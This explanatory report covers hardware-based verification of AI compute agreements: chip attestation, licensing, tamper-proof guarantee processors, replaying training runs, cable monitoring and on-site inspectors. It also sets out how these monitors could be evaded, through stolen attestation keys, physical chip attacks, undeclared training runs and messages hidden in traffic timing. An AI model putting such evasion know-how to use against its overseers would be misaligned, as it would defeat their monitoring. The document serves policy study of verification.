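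Newer systems record more of the work. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that hashes the data, the model and the operation, and signs the result. Training data is often too big for the computer's protected memory, and training programs read it in random order. The prototype therefore hashes each item as the program reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't change the total. A developer could use it to prove that a model came from a particular dataset without showing anyone the model or the data. The prototype slowed common operations by less than 11 percent.

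Even a perfect record of one training run does not show that there were no others. A developer could report honestly on 90 permitted runs and leave out the ninety-first. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which chips would issue certificates for all their work, and the owner could not delete or skip any of them. The scheme depends on startup checks that the owner cannot switch off without leaving evidence.

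The purpose of a computation is harder to verify, and better security would not solve that problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, give the example of a program that looks for weaknesses in other software. The chip cannot detect whether its user wants to repair those weaknesses or exploit them. A rule that chips can help to check has to refer to properties of the computation itself, such as the number of operations, the kind of training data or the model's score on a test. Shavit suggests combining these, for instance in a rule that a model trained on writing code with more than a certain number of operations must not exceed a certain score.

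### Who the report was meant to protect

Engineers developed attestation mainly for customers who rent computers. A hospital that analyses patient records in the cloud would want to know that the cloud company cannot read them. A secure enclave is a protected area inside a processor. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that it lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. Attestation lets the customer check that the enclave is genuine and running the right program.

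This protection no longer slows chips much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent, and training on eight chips by 10 to 13 percent. They work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. But their figures suggest that the slowdown need not stop data centres from using it.

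A false report would harm the hospital, but a developer that is breaking an arms-control agreement wants the verifier to receive one, and the developer may also own the data centre. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to collude against the verifier. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this was unlike the threats they usually plan for.

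A threat model sets out which attacks a system should resist. In the one Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's system, the attacker can control the host computer and even unplug the AI chip. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, because these are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, including swapping one AI chip for another. These exclusions are reasonable when a hospital rents chips from a reputable company, but much less reasonable when the possible attacker is a government that has thousands of chips to practise on and can accept ruining some.

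In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys. A false report signed with a stolen key can pass the signature check, and a remote verifier cannot tell it from a true one. Schneier rejected the excuse that the attacks that year needed physical access, since secure enclaves are supposed to withstand attackers who have it.

The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia issues the root certificate, publishes the approved hashes and says which certificates it has revoked. A Chinese verifier would therefore have to trust an American company, and an American verifier checking Huawei's chips would have the same problem. Gu and colleagues found Nvidia's system hard to examine because much of its software is secret and several of its security processors appear in public documents only in diagrams. They tried to read all 4.2 million positions in one of the H100's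 control areas with the protection switched on. Nearly all returned nothing useful, but 1,042 still gave values, and they asked Nvidia to explain their purpose. These readable positions are not evidence of a back door, but a suspicious government could not rule one out.

### Turning a report into a restriction

Attestation does not stop a chip from doing forbidden work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, shows how similar security features could. Under his scheme, offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that names one chip, has a unique number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip checks the signature and checks that it has not used the licence before. It then counts down the allowed cycles as it works and halts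 at zero.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, it would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds,

or about a week. The owner can load the file by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

The chip only counts cycles and does not have to recognise any particular kind of work, so Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. But licensing cannot separate permitted training from forbidden training, so the regulator has to make that distinction when deciding who gets a licence.

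For this to work, the chip must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it must have an identity that the owner cannot change and some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. It also needs rollback protection, a minimum version number that can rise but never fall, so that the chip rejects older software. Nvidia's mining limit lacked something like this, so owners could keep using the faulty driver after Nvidia withdrew it. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the main security features. But rollback protection does nothing if the owner never installs the update. Petrie would therefore have chips attest to their minimum version, which means his restriction relies partly on truthful reporting.

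The chip may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory for recording used licences. If it has 100 bits and each licence uses one, weekly licences would fill the memory in less than two years. For the memory to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh permission each time it starts.

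Licensing also depends on keeping the regulator's signing key secret, because anyone who obtained it could license every chip covered by the scheme. Petrie therefore suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. He estimated in 2024 that manufacturers could deliver a firmware version within a year and a more secure hardware version in two to four years. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends licensing, on the grounds that even imperfect security would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

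If somebody can decline to renew a chip's licence, the licence works as an off switch, which Nvidia objects to. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement, in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would know which chips were running but could not stop any, so the licences would serve only as a form of detection.

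### Hardware that can do either

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small separate computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If someone tried to break in, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

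With these additions, an owner could prove that a training run stayed below a limit on operations without revealing the exact count or anything about the model. Different software on the same processor could make the chip stop at that limit. The software could require several governments to approve any change to the rules. Owners might also have to install updates about every three months, or the processor would block the chip.

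This requires far more of the hardware than licensing does. Both sides would have to be able to inspect the design and supervise production, and the enclosure would have to withstand tampering in a government laboratory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the processor and the enclosure as separate products, partly because it may be important for different parties to make them. The processor also needs a reliable clock for any rule that depends on time. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect development to take several years. Early versions might use a network card as the processor, and ordinary locks, seals and cameras as the enclosure.

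If the hardware only reports, governments still have to respond to violations. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to argue that such an agreement could hold. They assume that detection comes early enough to leave a violator with at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that follows. The race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. On the simplest reading, in which defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth at most

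0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

times as much as complying. That is roughly break-even, and it takes little to upset it. A government that saw only a 2 percent risk of catastrophe would get 1.10 and might cheat.

### Checking the work by repeating it

All these designs ask the verifier to trust something attached to the owner's chip. Another approach is to collect evidence that the verifier can test on its own equipment. Shavit's plan for doing this is the best known:

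1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their snapshots and ask for the transcript that explains each one.
4. The verifier and the developer together repeat parts of the training from the transcript, and check that the results lead to the snapshot.

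A developer hiding a forbidden run would need an innocent transcript that led to the same numbers. That is difficult, but Baker and colleagues warn that developers may be able to fake results they never computed, and they want extra tests to catch this. Repeating a calculation on AI chips may also give slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to accept a close match, which a cheater could exploit.

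Shavit's proposal still depends on the owner's chips to save honest snapshots. Baker and colleagues describe a version that instead combines repeated work with power meters and other sensors. The verifier repeats samples of the declared work to check that it is real, and uses the sensors to check whether it accounts for everything the chips did. The precision needed depends on the rule's ceiling on operations. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier accounts for 95 percent of them, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ are left. That is below a ceiling of 10²⁵ but above the lowest proposed ceiling of 10²⁴. Power meters have not yet reached such precision without strong assumptions.

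The two sides also need somewhere to repeat the work, because no company will send its best model to a rival government. Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, and the developer would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. The verifier might learn only whether the work had passed the check. This could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman blame for the rarity of arms control. But Scher and Thiergart say computing facilities that both sides trust would be difficult to achieve.

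### Watching the cables

A verifier can also monitor the data that enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every data link between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. Each device hashes all the traffic on its link and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks whether the declared work produces it.

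The number of checks does not grow with the amount of traffic. If the developer has misreported one record in a thousand, then 3,200 random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

In this unusual design, neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, lets the developer see every hash sent to the verifier. The developer can confirm that no secrets are going out with the hashes, but it cannot alter what the verifier receives.

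The developer could try to hide a message in the timing of network traffic, or in the parts of it that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers. The device would therefore adjust the timing and replace those numbers. Both sides would contribute random numbers to generate the replacements, using a method that lets neither control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would make it hard to send the results of forbidden work over the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the work or stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so somebody would have to guard the building. Monitors between the chips inside would reveal more about the computing, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the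 hardware that connects the chips.

### Seals, cameras and resident inspectors

Much of this equipment needs protection from the data centre's owner. A tamper-proof case is meant to resist a break-in or destroy the secrets inside. A tamper-evident case only has to show that somebody opened it, which is easier to achieve but useless unless an inspector checks it. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a random sample of cases and use tamper-evident cameras to watch the chips between visits.

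Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include repeating declared work. Inspectors are popular partly because governments could send them now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A resident inspector with cameras comes closer to continuous monitoring. However, the paper quotes a judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

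Koopmanschap and Barten think an inspected site can be controlled even if the technology works less well than hoped. They favour an arrangement in which inspectors at first have continuous access to the chips, while cameras and sensors monitor the work. If doubts remain about some of the hardware, the operator switches it off and the inspectors confirm that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. Inspectors can confirm that the machines have no electricity without understanding the computation. But shutdowns are expensive, and a government might hesitate to accept an agreement that could shut down its largest data centres whenever the verifier was unsure.

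### Six layers, three of them nearly ready

Baker and colleagues group most of these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. They describe readiness in words and do not put dates on it:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Some features are common, but security problems are severe and many chips may need replacing |
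| Network monitors | Devices compare traffic with declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors check that declared work accounts for all computing, and trusted chips repeat samples | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain and trusted clusters do not exist |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use, with unclear effectiveness |
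| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, with unclear effectiveness |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Already in use elsewhere, with unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues expect a determined government to be able to get around the three technical layers until there is substantial progress on the open problems. The other three layers rely on people, and large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a violator could use a smaller, more carefully chosen group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs.

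Several layers help most if they fail independently, as with repeated chances to detect a nuclear test, but these layers may not fail independently. A government that vets its staff strictly weakens whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once, and both kinds of external device depend on somebody keeping the owner from tampering with them.

### Data centres and DVD players

Baker and colleagues favour verification, but their report contains much of the evidence for expecting controls on AI chips to fail as copy protection did. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. Chip companies have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security, and they usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip.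 Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If software can exploit the flaw, a cheater can use the same attack on every chip in the building, much as DeCSS worked on every DVD.

Supporters can answer that a large data centre is very different from a home with a DVD player. The verifier knows who owns the data centre, and inspectors can visit. An engineer who takes a chip to a laboratory leaves an empty slot, and one who works on it in place has to avoid the cameras. Owners of copy-protected devices could work on them in private for as long as they liked, but monitoring a data centre removes much of that opportunity. The breaks in DVD encryption and Nvidia's mining limit are therefore weak evidence of how well a chip's protections would hold up in a monitored data centre.

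The argument that tampering with thousands of chips costs too much is weaker. If a physical attack cost $10,000 a chip, a third of the chip's price, attacking a thousand H100s would cost $10 million, and that many can reach the lowest proposed ceiling in 29 days. A government that badly wanted the result would pay $10 million. Hiding a thousand attacks from inspectors and its own staff would be harder, so the supporters' case depends mainly on people being present at the site.

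The comparison with copy protection becomes stronger once a forbidden training run has finished, because the trained model is a file. Shavit warns that people could copy such a model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, far from any monitored building. The verifier would then be in the same position as a film studio after the first leak. A method that reliably finds violations six months later may be good enough for punishing a government but too slow to keep the model from spreading. Monitoring the cables would help, because it could catch the model as it leaves.

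Inspectors can also lose their access, as the IAEA's did when North Korea expelled them in 2002. If a government expelled inspectors from its data centres, the verifier would have only the chips' remote reports to rely on, while the chips' owner would have the time and privacy to attack them. But the expulsion would be obvious, and other governments could respond to it without waiting for proof of a forbidden training run.
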